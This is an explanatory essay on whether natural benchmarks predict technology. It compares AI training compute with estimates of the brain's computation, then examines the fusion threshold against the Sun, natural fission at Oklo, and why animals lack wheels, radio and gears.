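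The rule is more believable when there is a reason to expect more of the variable to help. For example, an engine with more power per pound can carry a heavier and clumsier structure. For neural networks, the reason is mostly empirical, since larger networks with more training have tended to do better.

### The human-lifetime milestone in December 2026

When Kokotajlo wrote, the largest artificial network was about a thousandth the size of a human brain. He deliberately left "size" and "training time" undefined, so anyone checking his milestone has to choose a measure. The simplest is total computation, which is the number of operations a brain performs per second multiplied by the roughly 10⁹ seconds in thirty years.

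Estimates of the brain's speed differ widely. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, cites Moravec's 1988 estimate of 10¹³ operations per second and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2001 estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a 2020 report on AI timelines, put the computation of a human lifetime at about ten times that of the largest models of the day. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on her forecast on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives about 10²³ operations for the largest of them, GPT-3. Cotra's lifetime figure is therefore about 10²⁴ operations, or 10¹⁵ per second.

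AI companies now use far more than that. Epoch AI puts the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The only figure for Anthropic's Mythos is an outside guess, also about 10²⁷, quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*.

| Estimate of the brain's speed | Computation in a human lifetime | Grok 4 exceeds it by | GPT-6 Astra exceeds it by about |
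|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 10¹³ per second | 10²² | 50,000 times | 100,000 times |
| Cotra, 10¹⁵ per second | 10²⁴ | 500 times | 1,000 times |
| Kurzweil, 2 × 10¹⁶ per second | 2 × 10²⁵ | 25 times | 50 times |

By Moravec's figure, GPT-3 had passed the milestone before Kokotajlo's essay appeared. Epoch AI found that the computation behind the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at that rate gives a date around the end of 2021 for Cotra's figure and late 2023 for Kurzweil's.

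Network size gives a different answer. Companies rarely publish it, but a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) guesses that some of Anthropic's Opus models use about 450 billion parameters at a time, out of a total perhaps eight times as large. On the scale that puts GPT-3 at a thousandth of the size of a brain, that total would put these models at about a fiftieth. If the guess is right, they passed the milestone in total computation only because they train on so much more material than a person encounters in a lifetime.

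AI has improved quickly since then. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an index that combines many tests, and finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and a year later Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR had few tasks long enough to test it further.

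The milestone passed three to five years ago by Cotra's or Kurzweil's figure, but no system yet matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. The few years Shorty allowed have not clearly run out, and flight came about nine years after the crossing in Chanute's data. Longs's view has held up worse so far. He said the milestone was not particularly relevant to forecasting, but the field has since made the fastest progress in its history.

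More computation was only part of the cause of the acceleration. Epoch AI notes that it coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more training by trial and reward. Astral Codex Ten reports that the computation used for training has recently grown 3.6-fold a year, while better methods have made each operation about three times as productive each year. Better methods therefore account for almost half the combined growth, measured in orders of magnitude. backslashN reports that Anthropic said most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier with at most a fifth of Grok 4's computation.

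### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued in December 2021 that nobody should use biological quantities to predict when AI will arrive, because brains and computers use resources so differently that the comparison is worthless. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but it would be absurd to predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks it is no more sensible to predict that it will arrive when a computer matches the brain's operations per second.

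In his view, the date depends on three things. One is how much computing is available, which forecasters can plot on a graph. Another is how fast people learn about intelligence and algorithms, which is much harder to plot. The last is how much computing AI would take at each level of knowledge, and he thinks people know almost nothing about this. The requirement falls as knowledge grows, the supply rises, and AI arrives when the supply meets the requirement. A forecaster can learn from the brain only how much computing evolution needed, using methods alien to ours.

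Chanute's table shows a similar fall in the engine performance needed for flight. A builder who switched from lifting screws to fixed wings could use an engine more than three times as heavy for the same power, even if engines had not improved. Yudkowsky remarked that people had predicted nuclear weapons and aeroplanes but not their dates: "heavier-than-air flight was called, but not flight in 1903."

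His main example is Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach 10¹³ operations per second by about 2010. They did so in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Commenters on the essay thought this reading was unfair. One pointed out that Moravec had expected the same power in a $1,000 computer only by 2030, and another quoted a heading in the book that predicted human equivalence in 40 years, or 2028. On that timeline, Moravec's forecast has not failed yet.

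The comparison with watts also proves less than Yudkowsky wanted, because AI has become more capable with more computation, while a computer does not become more capable by drawing more electricity. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman added that computing had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of people working on AI by only a few, so forecasters should pay most attention to computing. That is a good reason to treat computation as a key variable, but it does not show that forecasters should watch for the brain's level of computation in particular.

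Yudkowsky's immediate target was the report Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Her report combined several biological estimates, including the amount of computation in one human lifetime and in all of evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her result as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50 percent by 2052. Yudkowsky expected it sooner. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* objects that most of his criticism is about assumptions the report explicitly does not make about how AI will develop.

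Both sides have been partly wrong so far. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT-type network, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of the time, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. According to Astral Codex Ten, networks have instead kept improving with scale in a mostly predictable way, and no new approach has replaced them. Cotra was right about that, but her date now looks about twenty years too late. She assumed that better methods would add about 30 percent a year to the value of each operation, but the actual gain was about 200 percent. A later version of her model, with corrected growth figures, gives a date of 2030.

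A forecast's date can depend more on the growth rate of effective computation than on the estimate for the brain. If a forecast has to cross twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance in Cotra's model, and effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year, as she expected, the crossing takes log 10¹² / log 3.6, or about 22 years. At the actual rate of 10.7-fold, it takes about 12. A thousandfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by about five years at the slower rate and three at the faster.

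## Fusion, a natural process whose method cannot be copied

Bird muscle was a natural milestone for flight, but the temperature at the centre of the Sun, about 15.7 million °C, was a poor one for fusion power. In 1978 the Princeton Large Torus, an American tokamak, heated its fuel to about 60 million °C, yet nearly fifty years later no fusion machine supplies electricity to a grid. The Sun's temperature was a poor milestone because the Sun uses a different reaction from a reactor, holds its fuel together by gravity, which no machine can do, and produces very little power for its size.

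### Why the Sun burns slowly

Atomic nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged. Two nuclei fuse only if they approach fast enough to get within range of the strong but very short-ranged nuclear force, so the fuel has to be extremely hot. At such temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, which expands and cools unless something holds it in.

In the Sun, gravity pulls the outer layers inward, and their weight presses on the centre with about 250 billion atmospheres and squeezes the gas there to 150 tonnes per cubic metre. Gravity also keeps the reaction steady, because a core that fuses too fast heats up and expands, which slows the fusion. But gravity is so weak that this takes an enormous mass. The smallest stars that can keep hydrogen fusing have about 80 times the mass of Jupiter, or 25,000 times that of the Earth.

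The Sun's fuel is ordinary hydrogen, whose nucleus is a single proton. Most of its energy comes from a chain of three reactions:

1. Two protons fuse and one of them turns into a neutron, which makes a nucleus of deuterium, or heavy hydrogen.
2. Within seconds, the deuterium fuses with another proton to make helium-3.
3. Two helium-3 nuclei fuse into ordinary helium and release two protons.

The first reaction is very slow. One proton has to turn into a neutron in the instant when two protons are close together, and the weak nuclear force, which causes that change, rarely acts so fast. An average proton in the Sun's core takes about ten billion years to react. This slowness has let the Sun last long enough for life to evolve, but a building-sized power plant needs a much faster reaction.

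The Sun emits 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, nearly all of it from a core of about 2.2 × 10²⁵ cubic metres, which averages 17 watts per cubic metre. Solar models give about 277 watts per cubic metre at the centre, where fusion is fastest. A resting person gives off roughly 100 watts from 0.07 cubic metres, or 1,400 watts per cubic metre, about five times the figure for the Sun's centre.

According to ITER's *Facts & Figures*, the reactor under construction in France should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power in 830 cubic metres of plasma, or about 600,000 watts per cubic metre. At the Sun's centre, producing 500 megawatts takes 1.8 million cubic metres of material weighing 270 million tonnes, whereas ITER's plasma will weigh about a third of a gram.

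| | Centre of the Sun | ITER, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Ordinary hydrogen | Deuterium and tritium |
| What holds it in | Gravity | Magnets |
| Temperature | 15.7 million °C | 150 million °C |
| Pressure | 250 billion atmospheres | A few atmospheres |
| Mass of a cubic metre | 150 tonnes | Less than a milligram |
| Average wait before a fuel nucleus fuses | About 10 billion years | A few minutes |
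| Power per cubic metre | About 277 watts | About 600,000 watts |

Most of the difference comes from the fuel. Deuterium has one neutron and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, has two, so no proton has to change into a neutron when they fuse. Even at the Sun's temperature, a deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus would react more than 10²³ times as readily as two protons. Raising the temperature to 150 million °C, which ITER's *The TOKAMAK* describes as ten times that of the Sun's core, makes the reaction about another 5,000 times faster. The reactor needs both advantages because its plasma is so thin.

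The Sun showed that fusion can release energy on a vast scale. But in 1934, physicists in Cambridge fused deuterium nuclei with a particle accelerator, which was an existence proof much closer to what a reactor does.

### The Lawson condition

Fusion fuel must be dense enough, hot enough and held together for long enough, as Tammy Ma of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). The British engineer John Lawson quantified these requirements in 1955.

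When deuterium and tritium fuse, they produce a helium nucleus with 3.5 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy and a neutron with 14.1. The neutron has no charge and flies out through the magnetic field. The helium nucleus stays behind and heats the plasma. A plasma that is half deuterium and half tritium can keep itself hot if this heating at least matches its losses:

¼ n² ⟨σv⟩ E ≥ 3nT / τ

Here n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily they fuse at a given temperature, E is the helium nucleus's 3.5 MeV, and T is the temperature in units of energy. The confinement time τ is the plasma's heat content divided by the rate at which it loses heat. Rearranging gives

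n T τ ≥ 12 T² / (⟨σv⟩ E).

The right-hand side depends only on temperature and is lowest at around 160 million °C. There it comes to about 3 × 10²¹, with density in nuclei per cubic metre, temperature in thousands of electronvolts (one of these is 11.6 million °C) and time in seconds. A tokamak with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far thinner than air, would have to keep its heat in for about two seconds. (This leaves out the energy that the plasma loses as radiation, which makes the real requirement somewhat stricter.)

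Only the product of density and confinement time matters, so engineers can make up for a short confinement time with a higher density. Lasers can crush a pellet of fuel to more than a hundred billion times the density of a tokamak plasma, and the fuel then needs to hold together for only about a tenth of a billionth of a second.

A reactor can also run below the full threshold if its operators keep heating the plasma from outside. Fusion gain, Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put in to heat the fuel. Helium nuclei carry a fifth of the fusion energy, so at a fixed temperature, reaching a given Q requires a fraction Q/(Q + 5) of the full product. Break-even (Q = 1) requires one sixth of it, and Q = 10 requires two thirds.

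*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Samuel Wurzel and Scott Hsu, 2025) plots the results of successive experiments against Lawson's condition. The tokamak record for Q is still 0.67, which the Joint European Torus (JET) in England set in the 1990s with 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. By the simple formula, ITER needs five to six times JET's product to reach its target of Q = 10.

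### Bombs, laboratory gain and electricity

If the task is only to release a lot of fusion energy, engineers achieved it on 1 November 1952, when the United States exploded Ivy Mike, its first full-scale hydrogen bomb. The explosion released as much energy as 10.4 million tonnes of TNT. More than three quarters of that energy came from fission in the uranium around the fusion fuel, but fusion still released about 10¹⁶ joules, more than a hundred million times as much as in any laboratory experiment since. A fission bomb supplied the heat and compression, and no part of the device had to survive the explosion.

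Laboratory gain took seventy years longer. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF), 192 laser beams enter a small metal can and heat its walls until they give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of a fuel capsule, which drives the rest inwards. In the 1960s the physicist John Nuckolls predicted that this would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy. According to Budil, he had only a pencil and a one-dimensional simulation, and NIF needed two million joules when it first got more fusion energy out than its lasers had delivered, in December 2022. Nuckolls's estimate was too low by a factor of more than a thousand, even though he understood the basic physics well.

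In NIF's best result, on 7 April 2025, 2.08 megajoules of laser light yielded 8.6 megajoules (about 2.4 kilowatt-hours) of heat, a gain of 4.13 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). According to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone*, each shot draws about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the ratio depends heavily on whether the input is counted as laser light or grid electricity.

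| Machine and what counts as input | Energy or power in | Energy or power out | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIF, laser light on the target | 2.08 MJ | 8.6 MJ of fusion energy | 4.13 |
| NIF, electricity from the grid | About 300 MJ | 8.6 MJ of fusion energy | 0.03 |
| NIF, electricity in and out, with a 40 percent efficient generator | About 300 MJ | 3.4 MJ | 0.01 |
| JET, heating of the plasma | 24 MW | 16 MW of fusion power | 0.67 |
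| ITER plan, heating of the plasma | 50 MW | 500 MW of fusion power | 10 |
| ITER plan, electricity in and out, if it had a 40 percent efficient generator | At least 300 MW | About 200 MW | Under 0.7 |

NIF's designers did not try to save electricity, and newer lasers waste much less. But even if a laser turned 10 percent of its electricity into light and a generator turned 40 percent of the heat into electricity, a plant would need a gain of 25 just to power its laser. ITER will have no generator, and World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) puts its electricity use at about 300 megawatts on top of the plasma heating.

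### The field in December 2026

NIF is still the only machine to have passed Q = 1. Its director, Gordon Brunton (2026), reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* that the operators had cut the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules because debris was damaging the final optics, and that they planned to restore it to 2.05 from the summer. An upgrade to 2.6 megajoules, due to start operating in 2032, should allow yields above 30 megajoules. NNSA (2026), the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons, approved the upgrade to help assess and modernise the stockpile, which is also NIF's main purpose.

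ITER's builders lowered the seventh of nine sections of the reactor's core into place on 25 and 26 November, and the last two are due in the second quarter of 2027, according to a Korean-language report from Xinhua (2026). ITER originally planned its first plasma for 2018, and later for 2025. ITER's Alain Becoulet attributed the latest delay to late deliveries, poor quality, trouble with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans. According to NEI Magazine, the project's leaders gave up the 2025 date because meeting it would have meant running a machine with known defects. Under the schedule adopted in 2024, research starts in 2034, the magnets reach full energy in 2036 and deuterium-tritium operation begins in 2039.

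Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), an American company, is using a stronger magnetic field in SPARC, a tokamak in Massachusetts that is much smaller than ITER. For a given plasma shape, the pressure that magnets can hold rises with the square of the field, and fusion power per cubic metre rises roughly with the square of that pressure, and so with the fourth power of the field. ITER's field is 5.3 tesla and SPARC's is 12.2, which in principle allows 28 times the power from the same volume. CFS gets the stronger field from high-temperature superconductors, which carry large currents without resistance in fields where older superconductors fail.

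In *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Stephen Shankland (2026) of Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) wrote in August that the company's SPARC machine would start operating "in coming months". CFS designed it for Q above 10. Outside experts had worried mainly about the magnets, and CFS has since tested 13 of the large coils that surround the plasma. This is the company's own account of a machine that has not yet run, but investors seem to find it convincing. World Nuclear News (2026), in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, described the August funding round as the largest by any fusion company since 2021.

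Helion fires two rings of plasma at each other and squeezes them with magnets. It plans to draw electricity directly from the changing magnetic field instead of boiling water, and its first power station is now due to reach full power by the end of 2030. Its intended fuel, deuterium and helium-3, releases fewer neutrons than deuterium and tritium but needs a higher temperature. General Fusion, a Canadian company, announced in October that it had heated plasma to roughly 12 million °C, which is cooler than the centre of the Sun. MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) treats this as one step of many. NNSA reported in August that Pacific Fusion had broken ground on a research and manufacturing campus in New Mexico.

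Governments are planning for a long wait for fusion power. On 2 December the European Commission published a strategy to have rules, industry and finance in place by 2034 so that companies can build commercial plants. Feore (2026) notes in *Brussels bets on fusion power* that 2034 is not a date for generating electricity.

### After the threshold

A machine that meets Lawson's condition is not yet a power station. Four fifths of the energy leaves in neutrons, which a thick blanket around the chamber must stop so that a coolant can carry the heat to a turbine. Much of the rest reaches the inner surfaces of the chamber. Energy Encyclopedia's *Record Breakers* puts the load on the worst-affected parts of ITER at 10 megawatts per square metre or more, about a sixth of the power that leaves each square metre of the Sun's surface. A laser plant also has to repeat its explosions. To produce 2.5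 gigawatts of heat from shots of 250 megajoules, almost thirty times NIF's record, it would need ten shots a second and 864,000 precisely made capsules a day.

Tritium supply is another problem. A plant with one gigawatt of fusion power burns about 56 kilograms of tritium in a year of continuous running. The world's civilian stock is a few tens of kilograms, most of it from one type of fission reactor, and half of any stock decays in 12.3 years. Fusion plants will therefore have to make their own by letting neutrons strike lithium in the blanket. Each fusion releases one neutron and uses up one tritium nucleus, so neutrons that escape or strike something else have to be replaced. To do this, designers add beryllium or lead, in which a fast neutron can knock out a second one. Nobody has yet run a fusion reactor on tritium that it bred itself. In July, Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced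 in *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme* (2026) that it would join a British programme on breeding tritium from lithium.

The same neutrons damage the machine. They knock atoms in the steel out of position and create helium inside it, which makes it brittle. A plant will therefore have to shut down periodically while robots replace radioactive parts. This adds to the cost, most of which comes from building the plant. Feore reports that the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution to ITER alone at €25.8 billion, more than the €18 billion to €22 billion that the European Parliament's researchers gave for constructing the whole project. The two figures presumably cover different things, but both are large sums for a machine that will not generate electricity.

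Engineers can't learn how to solve any of these problems from the Sun, because its main reactions release no neutrons, it has no walls, and it doesn't need tritium.

### Is control the obstacle?

The Sun's low power changed the course of an online exchange about Kokotajlo's key-variable argument, which predicts that engineers will succeed soon after they match nature on the most important quantity. A commenter on his essay suggested fusion as a test. If machines reached sufficient temperature and pressure but still failed because nobody could control the plasma, that would seriously weaken the argument.

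Kokotajlo at first thought that control looked like a key variable for fusion, since machines had matched the Sun's temperature and pressure for some time. He guessed that fusion differs from flight because more engine power makes an aircraft easier to control, while more heat and pressure might not do the same for a plasma.

The commenter replied that control could not be the whole explanation, because "even a perfectly controlled ounce of a replica sun" would yield little energy. An ounce of material at the Sun's centre produces about 50 millionths of a watt, which strongly supports this. The commenter thought that reactors have to meet a much higher standard than the Sun and had not met it yet. Hydrogen bombs show that enough heat and pressure can make up for a lack of control, and a power station could even run on them, though that would be unwise. A 50-kiloton bomb every 19 hours would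 supply three gigawatts of heat. The commenter expected plasma instabilities and neutron damage to matter about as much in the long run as wing shape did for aircraft. Kokotajlo deferred to this and concluded that fusion was no counterexample, because the Sun is too unlike a reactor.

Both of them accepted too easily that machines had matched the Sun's pressure. Laser implosions had matched it for a fraction of a billionth of a second, but a tokamak works at a few atmospheres.

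The commenter was right about the threshold. It is harder to say whether control is a separate obstacle, because Lawson's product includes confinement time, and how fast a plasma loses heat depends largely on turbulence and instabilities. In 1982 physicists found that a tokamak plasma suddenly holds its heat much better once the heating power is high enough. According to Lee's *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (2026), they could not reliably predict how much power this takes until a Swiss team published a model this autumn. More power did make the plasma behave better here, contrary to Kokotajlo's guess, but nobody had planned the improvement. Better control can also raise the pressure. Britain's MAST Upgrade tokamak reached its own record pressure this year by overcoming instabilities, according to World Nuclear News' *Latest MAST Upgrade experiments achieve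 milestones* (2026).

In February 2025, NIF's lasers delivered about 2 megajoules to a target of a new design, which released 5 megajoules. In April, they delivered almost the same energy to another target of that design, which released 8.6 megajoules. Livermore attributes the increase to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser light. Near the ignition threshold, better workmanship can therefore raise the yield as much as a large increase in laser energy.

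SPARC will test the commenter's view more directly. Its design is fairly conventional except for a much stronger magnetic field. If it passes Q = 1 within a year or two of starting up, brute force will have done for fusion roughly what light engines did for aircraft. If it reaches its design field and still falls well short of Q = 1, the cause will probably be the plasma's behavior.

Either result would make the natural milestone look useless. The variable that CFS increased has no counterpart in the way the Sun holds its fuel, and the target comes from Lawson's equation. Chanute could similarly estimate the power a flying machine needed, but nobody has such an equation for intelligence. AI forecasters who use the brain's figures instead can't check, as fusion researchers can, whether nature's figures are close to the ones they need.

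### Fission, with no known precedent

Fission went much faster, although engineers knew of no natural precedent for it. They had a reactor running four years after the discovery of fission, and in 1954 the Soviet plant at Obninsk began to supply electricity to a grid.

The physics explains why controlled fission came sooner than controlled fusion. A neutron has no charge, so a uranium nucleus does not repel it, and it can split the nucleus at room temperature. Each split releases two or three more neutrons. If on average at least one of them splits another nucleus, the reaction sustains itself, with no need to heat or confine anything. Chicago Pile-1 needed enough pure uranium, something to slow the neutrons down, and rods that absorb neutrons to control the reaction. A small share of the neutrons emerge seconds after the split, which gives operators time to move the rods.

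When the natural reactor at Oklo in Gabon ran, uranium-235 made up about 3.7 percent of natural uranium, close to the level in the fuel of many modern power stations. Today its share is 0.72 percent, because it decays faster than the more common uranium-238. Groundwater seeped into the ore and slowed the neutrons enough for a chain reaction. The heat boiled the water away, which stopped the reaction until the rock cooled and the water returned. Xenon trapped in the minerals suggests a cycle of about half an hour on and two and a half hours off.

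The discovery of Oklo in 1972 came too late to affect any forecast. If geologists had found the site in 1940, it would have settled whether a chain reaction was possible, which physicists then doubted, but it would not have given them a design. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons to sustain a reaction in today's natural uranium, so a copy of Oklo would have failed, and Enrico Fermi's team used graphite instead. The theory that engineers developed for their own reactors later helped predict natural ones. In 1956, sixteen years before anyone found a natural reactor, the chemist Paul Kuroda used that theory to work out that ancient uranium deposits could have become reactors.

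## What living things have not built, and why

Many inventions, including radio and the jet engine, have no counterpart in any known organism. A forecaster who thinks that birds made aircraft look feasible may conversely conclude that these inventions must be hard to build, because evolution has not produced them in billions of years. Whether this inference works depends on why evolution has not produced them, a question biologists have discussed most thoroughly for the wheel.

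### Why animals have no wheels

A wheel can turn any number of times on its axle while the body above it stays upright. Many organisms roll without wheels. Pangolins and some spiders roll away from predators, and the dead tops of tumbleweeds blow across plains and scatter seeds, but the whole animal or plant top turns over.

The anatomist Michael LaBarbera discussed why animals don't have wheels in *Why the Wheels Won't Go* (1983). In his opening, which Improbable Research's *Again, Why Don’t Animals Have Wheels?* (2013) reprints, he calls the question "part of the professional folklore" of biology. According to Science Musings (1993), LaBarbera thought animals lack wheels mainly because wheels would not suit the places where animals live, rather than because bodies cannot grow them.

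On hard, level ground wheels waste very little energy. But medium to hard soil resists a rolling wheel five to eight times as much as concrete does, and sand ten to fifteen times. Steps are worse. To pull a wheel of radius r over a step of height h from a standstill, someone pulling horizontally at the axle needs a force

F = W √(2rh − h²) / (r − h),

where W is the weight on the wheel. If the step is a tenth as high as the radius, the force is about half the weight. A six-inch kerb in front of a 24-inch wheelchair wheel takes 1.7 times the weight, and no horizontal pull will get a wheel over a step as high as its axle. Small obstacles are far more common than large ones, so a mouse on wheels a centimetre across would keep meeting pebbles and twigs that it could not cross. Legs can step over them, and can also climb, dig and grasp.

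LaBarbera made a similar case against propellers. A ship's propeller turns about 60 percent of its power into thrust and a typical aircraft propeller about 80 percent, while a flexible foil such as a fish's tail can reach 96 percent. But these figures compare typical propellers with the best foils, and the propeller of the pedal-powered *Gossamer Condor* reached 88 percent.

People have also given up wheels where the ground did not suit them. The University of Houston's *A Man with Wheels?*, which draws on an essay by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, recounts that chariots were used across North Africa and the Middle East for 2,000 years, until the Romans left and people switched to camels. One boy could manage six camels, while a cart needed a driver, several thirsty oxen and a decent road. Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel* mentions that people in Central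 America made toy animals on wheels but no full-sized vehicles. They already had the idea of the wheel, so their lack of carts does not show that it was hard to think of.

Gould himself thought that wheels work well and that the obstacle is how animals are built. A wheel has to be separate from the body, so blood vessels and nerves cannot reach it. Oxygen could still seep across the gap by diffusion, which takes a time of roughly

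t = x² / 2D,

where x is the distance and D, for oxygen in water, is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second. Oxygen crosses a thousandth of a millimetre, about the width of a bacterium, in a quarter of a millisecond. A millimetre takes four minutes and a centimetre takes seven hours, so a living wheel on a dog would suffocate. A wheel of dead material, such as the keratin in hooves, would not need oxygen, and the animal could turn it with a crank, as a cyclist does. But the animal would then have no obvious way to replace the material that wore off.

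In a 1996 article quoted in Live Science's *Why Don't Any Animals Have Wheels?*, the biologist Richard Dawkins raised a different objection. He suggested that the wheel may lie on "the other side of a deep valley", meaning that it could evolve only through intermediate stages that leave the animal worse off. A wheel that does not yet turn is only a burden, whereas an eye can improve step by step from a light-sensitive patch to a pit, a pinhole and finally a lens, and each stage helps its owner.

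David Anthony, an anthropologist quoted in the Scientific American article, thinks people could not have developed the wheel in phases either, because the axle ends and the holes in the wheels had to be smooth, round and closely fitted. For the same reason, he thinks nobody could have made one before copper chisels became common around 4000 BC. Alacoque and colleagues' gradual route from rollers avoids this difficulty because the wheels and axle turn together in open sockets, which need a much less exact fit. A device that seems to have no useful halfway stage may have one that nobody has thought of yet.

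### Rotary motors, a spinning rod and a pair of gears

Every known organism contains a rotary machine, the enzyme ATP synthase. Protons flow through it and turn a central shaft, and each full turn makes three molecules of ATP, which cells use as fuel. About half of all known bacteria also have flagella, each driven by a motor at its base that runs on a similar flow of protons. Some of these bacteria swim 60 times their own length in a second.

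Rotation suits a bacterium because water is extremely viscous at that scale, and a swimmer stops the instant it stops pushing. A turning corkscrew always pushes the same way, whereas a stiff tail swung back and forth would undo its progress on each return stroke. The flagellum also avoids Gould's supply problem because it is dead protein, and new pieces travel up a narrow channel in its middle and attach at the far end.

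The bacterial flagellum, a rotating tail used for swimming, could evolve in steps because the intermediate stages were useful for other things. Parts of its motor closely resemble a device that some bacteria use to inject toxins into other cells, and both probably descend from simpler equipment for exporting proteins. Archaea, another group of single-celled organisms, separately evolved a rotating tail from different parts. The biochemist Michael Behe argued that the flagellum, his best-known example, could not have evolved in steps because it fails if any of several parts is missing, but that does not rule out earlier stages with other functions.

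Some animals even have a freely turning part inside them. Many clams and snails have a crystalline style, a rod that sticks out into the stomach. Tiny hairs turn the rod, which winds in strings of mucus. It slowly dissolves and releases digestive enzymes while the animal adds new material. An animal can therefore grow a detached, rotating part as long as the part is not alive, but no animal is known to travel on one.

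Gears were also missing from the list of known natural mechanisms until 2013, when Malcolm Burrows and Gregory Sutton reported in *Interacting Gears Synchronize Propulsive Leg Movements in a Jumping Insect* that young planthoppers have a curved strip of 10 to 12 teeth at the top of each hind leg. The strips mesh, so both legs push off within about 30 millionths of a second of each other. Nerves are too slow to synchronize the legs this closely, and a planthopper would spin if its legs pushed at different times. Because the gears turn through only part of a circle, they can stay attached to living tissue. The insects lose them at their final moult, and adults jump well without them. Burrows and Sutton suggested that this may be because a young insect can replace a broken tooth at its next moult, but an adult no longer moults.

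### Five reasons for an absence

Organisms may lack a device for any of five reasons, and often several apply at once.

| Reason for the absence | Example | Does it make the task hard for engineers? |
|---|---|---|
| No workable intermediate forms | Perhaps a wheel that bears weight | Seldom; they can work on something that is useless until it is finished |
| No benefit to the organism | Wheels where there are no roads | No; people want different things and can build roads |
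| Unsuitable materials or temperatures | Smelted metal | Only if the engineers' own materials fail too |
| The need for growth and repair | Perhaps gears in adult planthoppers | No, unless the machine has to grow or repair itself |
| Too little time | Most possible proteins | Yes if they must search by trial, less so if they can calculate |

Intermediate forms and materials probably both help explain why living things have not evolved radio. A transmitter is of little use until other animals have receivers. Electric fish signal to each other with pulses of current, up to about 2,000 a second, but an efficient aerial for that frequency would be about 37 kilometres long. A fish could carry a 10-centimetre aerial, but that needs a current that oscillates about 750 million times a second, far faster than any nerve or muscle cell can. Heinrich Hertz reached comparable frequencies in the 1880s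 with sparks between pieces of metal.

Living things do not smelt metal or build jet engines or fusion reactors because these tasks require temperatures too high for life. *TRIZ Evolution Trends in Biological and Technological Design Strategies* (Bogatyrev and Bogatyreva, 2009) points out that organisms work within a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, while engineers routinely go outside it. The most heat-tolerant microbe known grows at up to 122 °C. Smelting copper takes about 1,100 °C, the flame in a jet engine reaches about 2,000 °C, and ITER's plasma is meant to reach 150 million °C. People smelted copper before they had carts and flew the first jet aircraft in 1939, but they still have no electricity from fusion. The absence of all three from living things therefore cannot help a forecaster tell which task people mastered in prehistory and which they have yet to finish.

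Heat was an obstacle for jet engineers too. Germany's wartime engines often lasted only 10 to 25 hours, partly because the country was short of heat-resistant metals. Living things and engineers share more of the obstacles to fusion, since both face the same force keeping nuclei apart. However, the evidence that these tasks are hard comes from metallurgy and physics, so a forecaster could have found it without studying animals.

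Proteins are the clearest case in which evolution has had too little time to try the possibilities. A protein is a chain of amino acids. With 20 standard kinds to choose from, there are 20¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰¹, possible chains of 1,000 amino acids. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes this space as too large ever to be explored in our universe. Some useful proteins are presumably missing from nature only because no organism has happened on them. In 2003 David Baker's laboratory used a computer to design Top7, a small protein with a fold nobody had seen in nature. The designers could calculate which chains were likely to fold, so they did not have to try the alternatives one by one.

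### Comparing the solutions

How much an absence means to engineers also depends on how differently engineers and evolution work. Julian Vincent and colleagues at the University of Bath tried to measure this difference in *Biomimetics* (2006). They used TRIZ, a method for solving design problems that the Russian writer Genrich Altshuller based on a huge collection of patents. TRIZ treats a problem as a conflict between two requirements, such as the need for a structure to be stiff yet flexible. The science writer Philip Ball gives a suit of armour, with its hinged plates, as one solution to that conflict. Altshuller's table has 39 features along each side, and its cells list the most common ways of resolving each conflict, chosen from 40 "inventive principles".

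The team analysed 500 biological phenomena, from cells to ecosystems, covering more than 270 functions, and identified about 2,500 conflicts and their resolutions. They condensed the biological and engineering sets into tables of six rows and six columns, headed substance, structure, time, space, energy and information. The similarity between the tables was 0.12, where 1 means identical. Ball reports that at sizes up to about a millimetre, engineers nearly always changed the type or source of energy, as in welding. Organisms of every size relied much more on information, such as by varying the shape and arrangement of a few materials.

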